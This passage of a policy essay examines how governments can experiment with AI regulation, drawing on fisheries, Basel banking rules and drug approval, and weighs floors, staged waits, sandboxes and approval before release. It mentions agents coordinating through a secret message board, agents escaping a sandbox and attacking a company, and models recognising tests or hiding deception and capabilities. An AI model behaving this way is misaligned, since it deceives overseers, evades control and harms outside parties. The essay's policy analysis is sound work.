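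Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study the second kind of problem, a pollutant whose damage people can reverse at a cost. They find that the best plan may be to cross the same threshold several times. When the steps between pollution levels are large, one crossing shows only that the threshold lies between the last safe level and the one just tried. Further trials can narrow that range only if the crossing can be reversed.

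*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulates the climate and the economy with this kind of learning. Possible tipping points raised the best carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The planet still warmed under the best policy, so the result supports limiting moves into unknown conditions rather than ruling them out.

In the example, managers who raise the catch by five steps run a 50% risk of collapse whether they do it all at once or one step at a time. Going gradually helps only if there is a warning before the threshold, or if the managers use the pauses between steps to learn something that makes them stop.

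The example also assumed that a collapse is visible at once. Liski and Salanié (2020), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study collapses that appear only after a delay. A planner who moved quickly to a given position then knows less about whether it is safe than one who reached it slowly, because a catastrophe may already have been triggered without yet being visible.

The pace of the steps can make a large difference to the chance that a collapse is already under way. Suppose that a collapse takes ten years on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing in each year after a crossing. Two fisheries have the same catch, and each has taken five steps without visible trouble. One took a step every year and has waited a year since the last, while the other took a step every decade and has waited ten years. The chance that a collapse is already under way is about 43% in the first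 fishery and 10% in the second.

The best choice for the first fishery depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back at the first crack and be closer to the shore when the ice breaks. If retreating would help in this way, the planner may do best to retreat, wait, and advance again if nothing happens. But if the damage would be the same anyway, the planner may become fatalistic and go even further. That is rational in the model but worrying in practice, because people can talk themselves into thinking it is too late for caution.

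Small steps are therefore a good way to learn if their effects appear before the next step and the system can return to its earlier state. The Grand Canyon beaches roughly met both conditions, but the cod met neither.

### How much of this applies to AI rules?

The clearest lesson is that a regulator needs some measure that does not depend on the companies it regulates. Cod managers relied partly on data from the fleet whose catch they were limiting, and California relies mainly on frontier developers to report their own incidents. Such information can mislead even when companies report honestly, as the trawlers' accurate catch rates did. The regulator must fund an independent measure before the law takes effect, while it can still record a baseline.

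A small trial may also miss what happens on a large scale. Canadian officials once proposed to test a recovery plan for Fraser River salmon on one or a few spawning grounds. Walters and a colleague objected that the fish might recolonise empty grounds only when the whole population was large, which a local trial would never show. The same may be true of AI agents. A test of a single OpenAI agent could not have revealed that hundreds would coordinate through a secret message board.

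Walters also suggests looking for a reversible action that imitates the irreversible one. On the Hudson River, campaigners wanted nuclear power plants to install cooling towers, costing up to $1 billion, because the plants were sucking in young fish. The plants could instead have scheduled their refuelling shutdowns for the same years to test whether the fish did better without them. A developer can do something similar by offering a model on its own servers before deciding whether to publish the weights. This would reveal some kinds of misuse, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards.

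Most of the differences between AI and a river make AI harder to manage. Lemoine and Traeger assume that conditions already reached without crossing the threshold remain safe. But a release policy that was safe for last year's models may be dangerous for this year's, and even an old model can become more dangerous when somebody finds a new way to use it. A government can therefore get closer to the threshold without changing its policy.

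Unlike fish, the subjects of an AI experiment may also try to influence the results. The cod data misled scientists only because of how the fish happened to gather, but a company can change what it reports, and some models can recognise a test. Repeating an experiment may make this problem worse, because the companies and models can adapt to it.

Finally, AI changes much faster than a fish stock. A regulator may see the effects of a reporting rule within months, rather than the decade it can take with salmon. But if a new frontier model appears every four months and a hidden danger takes a year on average to be discovered, developers will typically have released about three more models before anyone learns that the first one was a mistake.

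## Does variety among rulebooks protect against a shared mistake?

If developers release three more models before anyone learns that the first was a mistake, governments may not have time to learn from each other's rules. Variety could still protect them. An investor who spreads her money over ten companies doesn't need to find out which one is badly run, because no single bankruptcy will ruin her. Similarly, if countries adopt ten different AI rules, some will probably work, whereas a mistake in a single shared rule would make them all fail.

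This hedging argument holds even if officials never look at a neighbour's results, so it doesn't matter that those results are hard to measure. But like the laboratories argument, it holds only if losses stay local.

### Ten rulebooks or one

Suppose ten jurisdictions each write their own rulebook, and each rulebook has an independent 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the harm from a flaw stays local, the chance that all ten jurisdictions fail is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all shared one rulebook with the same chance of a flaw, it would be 20%.

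Variety makes failures less likely to happen together, although the average is two out of ten either way. With ten separate rulebooks, the chance that five or more fail is only about 3%. That is valuable if the places that got it right can help the ones that didn't.

If a flaw in any one rulebook is enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone, variety increases the risk. If each rulebook independently has a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one of ten is flawed is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, compared with 20% for a single shared rulebook.

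That comparison exaggerates the danger of variety, because developers may work under a flawed rule for years without disaster. Suppose each jurisdiction has one developer, who can cause a catastrophe only if the local rule is flawed. The table shows how the total risk varies with the probability that a developer under a flawed rule causes a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe from each developer under a flawed rule | One common rulebook | Ten independent rulebooks |
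|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 65.1% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 89.3% |

The common rulebook has the lower risk in every row, because its flaws affect every jurisdiction or none, and ten causes of a shared catastrophe are hardly worse than one. In the first row, though, this advantage would disappear if the common rulebook had a 25% chance of being flawed instead of 20%. Governments that write a rulebook together can pool their experts but also have to bargain, so the result could be better or worse than the rulebooks they would have written alone.

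### What the Basel rules did

Romano (2019) argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* that a common banking rule may have helped turn an American mortgage crisis into a worldwide one. The argument is based on the Basel Accords, the international standards for how much capital a bank needs. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything.

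The accords required more capital for assets that regulators considered riskier. A bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 business loan, $40 for a $1,000 mortgage, and only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by many mortgages. The capital required for one $1,000 mortgage was therefore enough for $2,500 of these securities.

When regulators drafted the first accord in the 1980s, they had some reason to favour mortgages, because most went to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, lenders were also making subprime loans to people with poor credit, who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave high ratings to securities built from these loans too, so the capital requirement stayed low. Regulators did not revise it, perhaps because subprime loans had performed well from 1998 to 2006 and changing the accords required agreement among many countries.

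Banks paid for many of these securities with short-term loans. When defaults rose, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing the loans. The banks had to sell. Because they held similar assets and used similar risk models, they sold at the same time and drove prices down further. Romano thinks the crisis might have stayed largely within the United States if banks elsewhere had not had the same incentive to buy.

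Banks might have crowded into the same assets even without the Basel rules. A manager who loses money along with everyone else is harder to blame, and a government that would let one bank fail will probably rescue them all if they fail together. Romano accepts this possibility but replies that the rules gave banks an obvious asset to crowd into.

The evidence from American banks is mixed. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2014), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much Across Banks?*, found that the typical bank held trivial amounts of these tranches, while some large banks held more than their core capital. If low capital requirements alone explained the purchases, the typical bank should have bought more. The big holders tended to be banks that created such securities. An earlier version, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (2011),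 concludes that these banks probably kept some to convince investors of the securities' quality, and gives less support to the idea that they were exploiting the capital rules.

*The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2017) provides evidence for Romano's view. In November 2001, American regulators cut the capital that banks had to hold against the highest-rated of these securities by four-fifths. Afterwards, banks with at least $50 billion in assets that were active in the business increased their holdings, while smaller banks hardly changed theirs. The rule seems to have mattered mainly to banks that were already well placed to use it.

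Miller studied a national rule that the United States adopted before it began moving to the version of the Basel Accords based on credit ratings. Regulators who write their rules separately can therefore still make the same mistake if they rely on the same idea, in this case that a high rating meant low risk.

Coffee, in *Extraterritorial Financial Regulation*, worries more about places with hardly any rules. The insurer American International Group took on enormous risks through an unregulated British subsidiary, and its near-collapse in 2008 led to a $182.5 billion US government rescue. Coffee expects some small countries to offer "financial casinos", because they can earn money from the business while larger countries pay for the rescue. He also opposes waiting for a worldwide rule, since banks can use the call for consensus to delay reform. He proposes that the United States and the EU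 agree on standards, then forbid their own banks to trade in markets that fall short.

Romano would keep the Basel Accords but let countries depart from them. Under the procedure in her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, other countries would review a proposed departure, monitor it, and withdraw permission if it made the world's banks less stable. This would limit risky departures as long as the monitors recognized the danger in time. They might have missed it before the 2008 crisis. Erel and colleagues found that banks with large holdings of highly rated securitization tranches had not looked riskier than others by the usual measures.

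### How independent are the AI rulebooks?

AI rulebooks have more in common than the hedging argument assumes. The American state laws share a FLOP threshold, and both they and the EU's code draw on safety frameworks written by companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, compared public documents from more than a dozen companies with the measures in a draft of the code's safety section. CSIS reports that the study found a great deal of alignment.

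This is convenient for the companies, but a weakness in their usual practice could pass into every law. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, which judged the risk management of every company it examined to be "weak to very weak" and gave the best one a score of 34%.

Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the protection that variety provides. Suppose that each of the ten rulebooks still has a 20% chance of being flawed, but there is a 10% chance that all ten share a blind spot, and the rest of the risk comes from their separate flaws.

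| | All ten flawed | At least one flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One common rulebook | 20% | 20% |
| Ten rulebooks that may share a blind spot | 10% | 72% |
| Ten independent rulebooks | 0.00001% | 89% |

When ten rulebooks are partly rather than fully independent, the chance that all ten are flawed rises from one in ten million to one in ten, while the chance that at least one is flawed falls only from 89% to 72%. Partly independent rulebooks therefore offer little protection against failing together, and they keep most of the added risk that a single flaw could hurt everyone.

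The rulebooks are most likely to share a blind spot in their tests. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, a Californian framework, an Illinois audit and a European risk report could all contain the same false reassurance. Credit ratings played a similar role before 2008, when a high rating let lenders accept collateral without investigating it themselves.

The rulebooks differ more in what they cover. The EU's rules apply to smaller models than the state laws do, so they might cover a danger from a small model that the state laws miss. The EU's code also includes large-scale manipulation, which CSIS finds in none of the American bills. British government scientists run their own tests, which makes their mistakes less likely to match the companies'.

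### One product under several rulebooks

Large developers sell in many places at once and must obey several rulebooks, so another rulebook may cover a danger that one omits. A developer that builds one product to the strictest rule then has to guard against that danger everywhere. If three independent rulebooks each have a 20% chance of omitting a danger, the chance that all three do is 0.8%. Adding a 10% chance of a shared blind spot, as in the table, raises that to about 10%.

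Overlapping rules can therefore protect against a shared catastrophe in a way that separate rules for separate developers cannot, but they offer no such protection against a developer that serves only its home market.

Different rulebooks also offer no protection against a misguided strict rule. If a state required developers to retrain a model until it passed every test for deception, the retraining might teach the model to hide its deception better. If the developer sold the same model everywhere, the damage would spread far beyond that state. If three independent rulebooks each have a 20% chance of containing a harmful requirement, a developer that must obey all three has a 49% chance of facing at least one.

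Legislators can sometimes remove such a rule quickly. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food, although experts broadly agreed the food posed no extra risk. Within a month of the law taking effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. Food companies could change their labels back, but a developer could not retrain copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

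### What does variety cost?

The usual objection to variety is that companies waste time complying with several versions of the same rule. The best measurements are in *SCITUS* (2026), which collected figures from 15 Canadian organisations, ten of them public bodies, that had to satisfy several jurisdictions. Assessing one AI system of medium complexity separately for an average of four jurisdictions took 192 to 256 hours. The organisations produced three to five sets of documents whose content overlapped by 60–70%, and still missed an average of 15% of the requirements. The study proposes a unified framework as the solution, so it may emphasise the burden, and its figures don't show what a frontier developer would spend.

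The closest available figure for the compliance burden on frontier developers comes from a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* reports an official estimate of 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups said this was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company estimated the cost at up to $815,500 a year for each company, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for a developer large enough to face the states' heavier duties.

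Official estimates of this kind are unreliable in both directions. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Staff time probably matters more than money, because few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. At 333 hours each, three separate state regimes would take about half of one person's working year. If the official estimate were ten times too low, they would take five people a full year. A large developer could spare five people, but a smaller one might have to take them away from testing. These estimates don't show how much safety work would go undone. Some of the paperwork is also safety work, since an engineer who has to explain a precaution may notice that it doesn't work.

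The burden is heavier for small companies. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, Kevin Frazier says that even updating a privacy policy can cost a start-up about a tenth of its monthly budget in legal fees. That is a good reason to avoid fifty rules on everyday uses of AI, but the frontier laws exempt most start-ups.

### One standard now or later?

Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for a single federal rule is strongest for developing AI models, which companies build once at great expense and sell nationwide. Some rules also work only if everyone follows them. In 1958, Congress created a federal aviation agency after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which had been flying under separate rules.

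The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* argues for one national strategy for a different reason. It claims that fifty frameworks would weaken the United States against China, and that states would either cut their rules to attract AI companies or use them to extract favours. A statement published with the EU code's safety chapter, and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes the chapter as the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global rules.

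Frazier doubts that states with identical rules would stay in agreement, because their courts and agencies would interpret the same words differently. He prefers experiments by companies, which might work for privacy settings because customers can compare them. But customers cannot protect themselves by switching companies after a competitor has published the weights of a dangerous model.

Critics of early uniformity worry most that a shared mistake will be hard to correct. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators raised the Basel capital requirements but still kept the preference for mortgages. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, complained that the reforms ignored the danger of large banks becoming alike. An American AI standard could also be hard to correct, because the FRONTIER Act would not let officials lower its coverage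 thresholds.

Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state laws had not appeared. It still hasn't for frontier models. The three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them costs little extra, but that similarity also means they provide little protection against a shared mistake. Replacing them with one good federal law would lose less variety than you might expect from going from three laws to one.

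The larger risk lies in what a shared law would standardise. Romano does not object to every shared rule. A limit on a bank's total borrowing, for example, would not have steered banks towards any particular asset. A shared duty to protect model weights or report their theft would similarly leave developers free to use different methods, and great harm could follow if one country omitted it. A law that accepted one test as proof of safety would be more like the Basel risk weights. It would give every developer a reason to train its models to pass that test, and any danger the test missed could then be present in all of them.

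## How can rules be tested while the worst outcome is kept off the table?

Governments can adopt common rules against irreversible failures and let each jurisdiction experiment with the rest. Other designs delay dangerous steps, give a rule an expiry date or keep a trial small. The argument that jurisdictions can serve as policy laboratories depends on five conditions: real variation, local effects, visible outcomes, correctable errors and governments that learn. Each design helps with some of these conditions, but none secures all five.

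### A floor with room above it

A regulatory floor is a small set of minimum protections that every jurisdiction shares, such as securing model weights, reporting thefts and testing a model for severe dangers before anyone publishes it. A state can add an audit or a shorter deadline but cannot remove any of the shared protections. This limits the losses that can spread while letting states try stricter rules.

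The example of the ten jurisdictions shows how a floor differs from a ceiling. When nine of them each had a 0.1% chance of causing a shared catastrophe and the tenth had a 10% chance, the total risk was 10.8%. Suppose a national rule would bring the risk in each jurisdiction to 1%. If the rule is a floor, the tenth improves to 1% and the other nine can stay at 0.1%, so the total falls to 1.9%. A ceiling would also prevent the nine from keeping their risk below 1%. If all ten settle at 1%, the total is 9.6%, only slightly lower than the 10.8% without a national rule.

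Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, and would let Congress override state frontier rules only on the specific points that a federal law covers. He sees more room for national rules on deepfakes and child safety. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia proposes nearly the reverse, leaving those subjects to the states and catastrophic risk to Washington. Fiefia is right that catastrophic risk needs a national rule, but Mowshowitz worries about what happens if that rule is too weak. A federal floor meets both concerns because it sets a national minimum that states can exceed.

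The floor may be wrong, though. States can add to a floor that is too weak, but if it is too strict, everyone shares the mistake and nobody is allowed to test the lighter rule that would reveal it. The best answer is to keep the floor short, limiting it to irreversible failures and specifying what developers must prevent without dictating how they train or test their models. Governments could also allow reviewed exceptions, as Romano proposed for banks. Some unnecessary burden would remain, but a government can repeal a needless security rule more easily than it can recover stolen model weights.

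A weak floor can also do political damage, because Congress may not pass another law for years. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared it would prevent stronger regulation later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

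No authority can set a minimum standard for the whole world. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Governments could all accept that principle and still disagree about whether a company may publish a particular model.

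### Duties that grow with the model

Under staged permission, a developer faces new duties or has to wait when tests show that its models have become more capable. Amodei (2026) outlined such a law for companies at or near the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor.

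Amodei would also let the government block the training or release of a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei had earlier considered limiting how much computing power companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

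The wait makes errors easier to correct, because people can examine a model before it influences its successors. But by the option-value calculations above, waiting has value only if it brings information. According to Parekh, during the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself, staff can still use the new model for safety and security research. A legal wait should probably require such research, because a company could otherwise wait 60 days and learn nothing.

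A wait that ends automatically is also weaker than a requirement for permission. American drug regulation once had a similar weakness. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that the 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Amodei's proposed power to block a model would fix this weakness if officials had enough staff to decide in time.

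Critics doubt that the wait would delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of two lengths in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he should stop.

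These results come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, but the reasoning is sound. A fixed wait can catch a problem that testers can find in two or three months, but it is a poor substitute for years of missing research.

Rivals limit how long one company or country can wait. Amodei notes that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over China is seldom longer than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers did not wait too, a 126-day delay would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure, and this illustrates why he wants a law.

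### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many small companies that make custom models cannot.

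The charge is worth taking seriously because Amodei's company would gain if rivals dropped out. But the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small custom models would be exempt. The cost would fall on a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders. A legislature could reduce that cost by paying for the tests, or by basing the duties on what a model can do rather than on how much paperwork its developer can produce. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also see dangers in small models, especially those people can download and alter. Exempting small models therefore protects competition but carries some risk.

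The leaked bill suggests a different kind of capture, in which companies obtain weak rules instead of expensive ones. Legislators can guard against both kinds by asking who would bear the cost of each provision and what danger it would prevent, no matter who proposed it.

### Rules with a date for revision

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study environmental regulation, use the term adaptive regulation for rules that governments plan from the start to revise. They distinguish discretionary revision, in which officials review the evidence and decide what to change, from automatic revision, in which the rule changes in response to new data in a way set in advance. A sunset clause is a blunter tool that makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

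Planned revision makes mistakes in a rule easier to correct. In the earlier example of a technology that was 80% likely to be safe, a strict rule was better than going ahead, but only if the state was at least 28% likely to lift the rule when good news came. A sunset clause lifts a rule by default, so it suits a ban or a long compulsory delay.

Automatic expiry suits basic protections badly. If a duty to secure weights lapsed because legislators were deadlocked, a theft during the gap could not be undone. Temporary limits on state regulation, such as the three-year override of state laws in the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, have the same problem. States would get their powers back after three years, but any weights that developers had published in the meantime would still be public.

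Thresholds need revision most often. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of S.B. 1047's $100 million cost threshold. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1, its reasoning model. California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define a frontier model and update the definition, under supervision by elected politicians.

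An agency that can tighten a threshold in a month can also loosen it after a month of lobbying. Automatic revision leaves less room for lobbying but gives companies a reason to manipulate the measurement. A reasonable compromise is to let officials tighten a protection quickly but require them to publish evidence and wait for comments before loosening it.

### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, officials relax a rule for a few companies and customers for a limited time, and watch what happens. For example, a state might let an AI system renew routine prescriptions at ten pharmacies, with a doctor checking every decision. The effects stay local and visible, and the state can end the trial in a day.

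Suppose the system renews 3,000 prescriptions without a serious error. If the cases are independent, the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. That estimate helps the state decide whether doctors still need to check every renewal, but it would be almost useless for assessing the risk of a failure that happened once in a million uses and killed thousands of people.

Frontier models are also a poor fit for regulatory sandboxes because the trial may not contain them. A pharmacy can serve only the patients who come to it, but OpenAI's agents escaped a technical sandbox and attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. Published weights cannot be contained at all. Regulatory sandboxes therefore make sense for testing how a hospital or a bank should use a model that has already been tested for severe risks. They should relax rules on use but not the protections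 in the floor.

### Sharing reports

A jurisdiction can learn from a neighbour's failure only if it hears about the failure in terms it understands. As examples from other fields, Mengesha describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents and the International Health Regulations' requirement that governments report certain health threats within a set time.

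AI regulators could agree on a core report that records what the model did, which safeguard failed, how long the failure went unnoticed and whether any copies of the model got out. It would include near misses, and each jurisdiction could add its own questions. If regulators had been exchanging such reports, a warning about the faulty tests behind Anthropic's four intrusions could have reached other developers that used similar tests.

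Secrecy is the main obstacle, because a thief or an attacker may learn what to do from a detailed report. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle such material securely. They would have states require public disclosure and leave confidential reporting to the federal government. That division is sensible as long as the federal government passes warnings back to the states.

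Common definitions carry another risk, because a gap in one of them would cause every regulator to miss the same events. Mengesha notes that AI failures often lack clear boundaries. For instance, a hacking incident might weaken a laboratory's protection against biological accidents. Mengesha also warns that AI may leave too little time to learn from experience, which is one reason for the proposed registry of emergency plans. A company that filed a plan might post a bond and lose it if the company failed to act when the trigger it had set was met. The bond would make the company's promises harder to ignore, but only if they were precise enough to tell whether the company had broken them.

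### Capacity first

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on being able to regulate well later. Governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, hire experts, test models and prepare rules that take effect only if specified events occur. Winter and Bullock argue that, for a technology this important, even a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be worth its cost to taxpayers.

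They favor starting early because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. They also favor restraint because governments predict technology badly and struggle to abandon rules they have adopted. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

This strategy helps governments observe more and learn better, with little burden on companies, but it does less to ensure that governments act. A government with excellent information about AI might still hesitate, as Canada's did over the cod quota, until a model's weights were public or its agents could no longer be controlled.

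Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if the danger becomes imminent. They wrote in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and before the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027. Building capacity is still worthwhile, but the case for keeping strong powers in reserve has since weakened. Their conditional rules are the most promising part of the strategy because legislators could decide before an emergency which finding would stop a release.

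### Approval before release

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine for sore throats after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It killed more than a hundred people. Federal inspectors tracked down the 234 gallons that remained, and Congress soon required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* uses the case to argue for similar approval of frontier models, which would work roughly like this:

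1. Before training a model above a high FLOP threshold, the developer applies for permission, forecasts the model's abilities and shows that its security measures work.
2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and lists the requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
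4. If the model passes, the regulator states how the developer may release it and what precautions must continue afterwards.

Requiring approval means a model is checked before release, which nobody can reverse. Inspectors could not collect every copy of a model as they could collect bottles of medicine. However, it is hard to know what to check. *Certified Safe* lists among the main challenges the lack of a complete set of requirements and of reliable experiments for them, as well as companies secretly using an unapproved model internally. Carpenter and Ezell had much the same doubt about copying drug regulation. A model that recognised its tests could win approval and become more dangerous because people would trust it.

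Sacks would rely on product liability instead, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability encourages care without requiring officials to predict what will go wrong. It works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but badly for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, which seems right.

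Until the tests improve, governments could require approval only where a mistake would be permanent, mainly for publishing the weights of the most capable models. A company that kept its model on its own servers could launch it under lighter rules, because the company could still withdraw the model.

Approval is also the design that works worst when rules vary between jurisdictions. Suppose ten jurisdictions each run their own approval scheme, and each has an independent 5% chance of judging a model wrongly. If a developer needs approval from all ten, a safe model has a 40% chance of being wrongly refused at least once. If a single approval is enough to publish the weights worldwide, a dangerous model has a 40% chance of being released.

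States can still help prepare for a single national scheme. *Certified Safe*, which favours comprehensive regulation over a patchwork, says the most urgent tasks are to improve tests and to specify when a model is ready for release. Illinois's auditors could contribute to both. Carpenter and Ezell similarly expected governments to learn things from lighter AI rules that they would need to know before adopting approval regulation. Variety is useful while the states are comparing methods, but one well-equipped authority, preferably acting with its counterparts abroad, should decide whether to release something that nobody can take back.

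### Matching the design to the failure

| Failure | Most suitable design | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair or unreliable everyday uses | Different state rules, sandboxes and liability | Governments may ignore each other's results |
| Harmful model on a developer's own servers | Shared incident reports and scheduled revision | Nobody may notice the harm for months |
| Publication of dangerous weights | A floor, with approval before publication | A developer outside the scheme may publish anyway |
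| Theft of weights | A floor on security, with a duty to report thefts at once | The developer may not detect the theft |
| Disclosed method of attack | Confidential warnings and the capacity to replace weak systems quickly | Others may find the method first |
| Help with a mass-casualty attack | A floor, capability triggers and approval | Tests may miss the ability |
| AI running outside anyone's control | Capability triggers, waits and a power to stop training | Models may hide what they can do, or officials may act too late |
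| Slow dependence on AI | Scheduled reviews and public funding to keep human experts in practice | No single event may force a decision |
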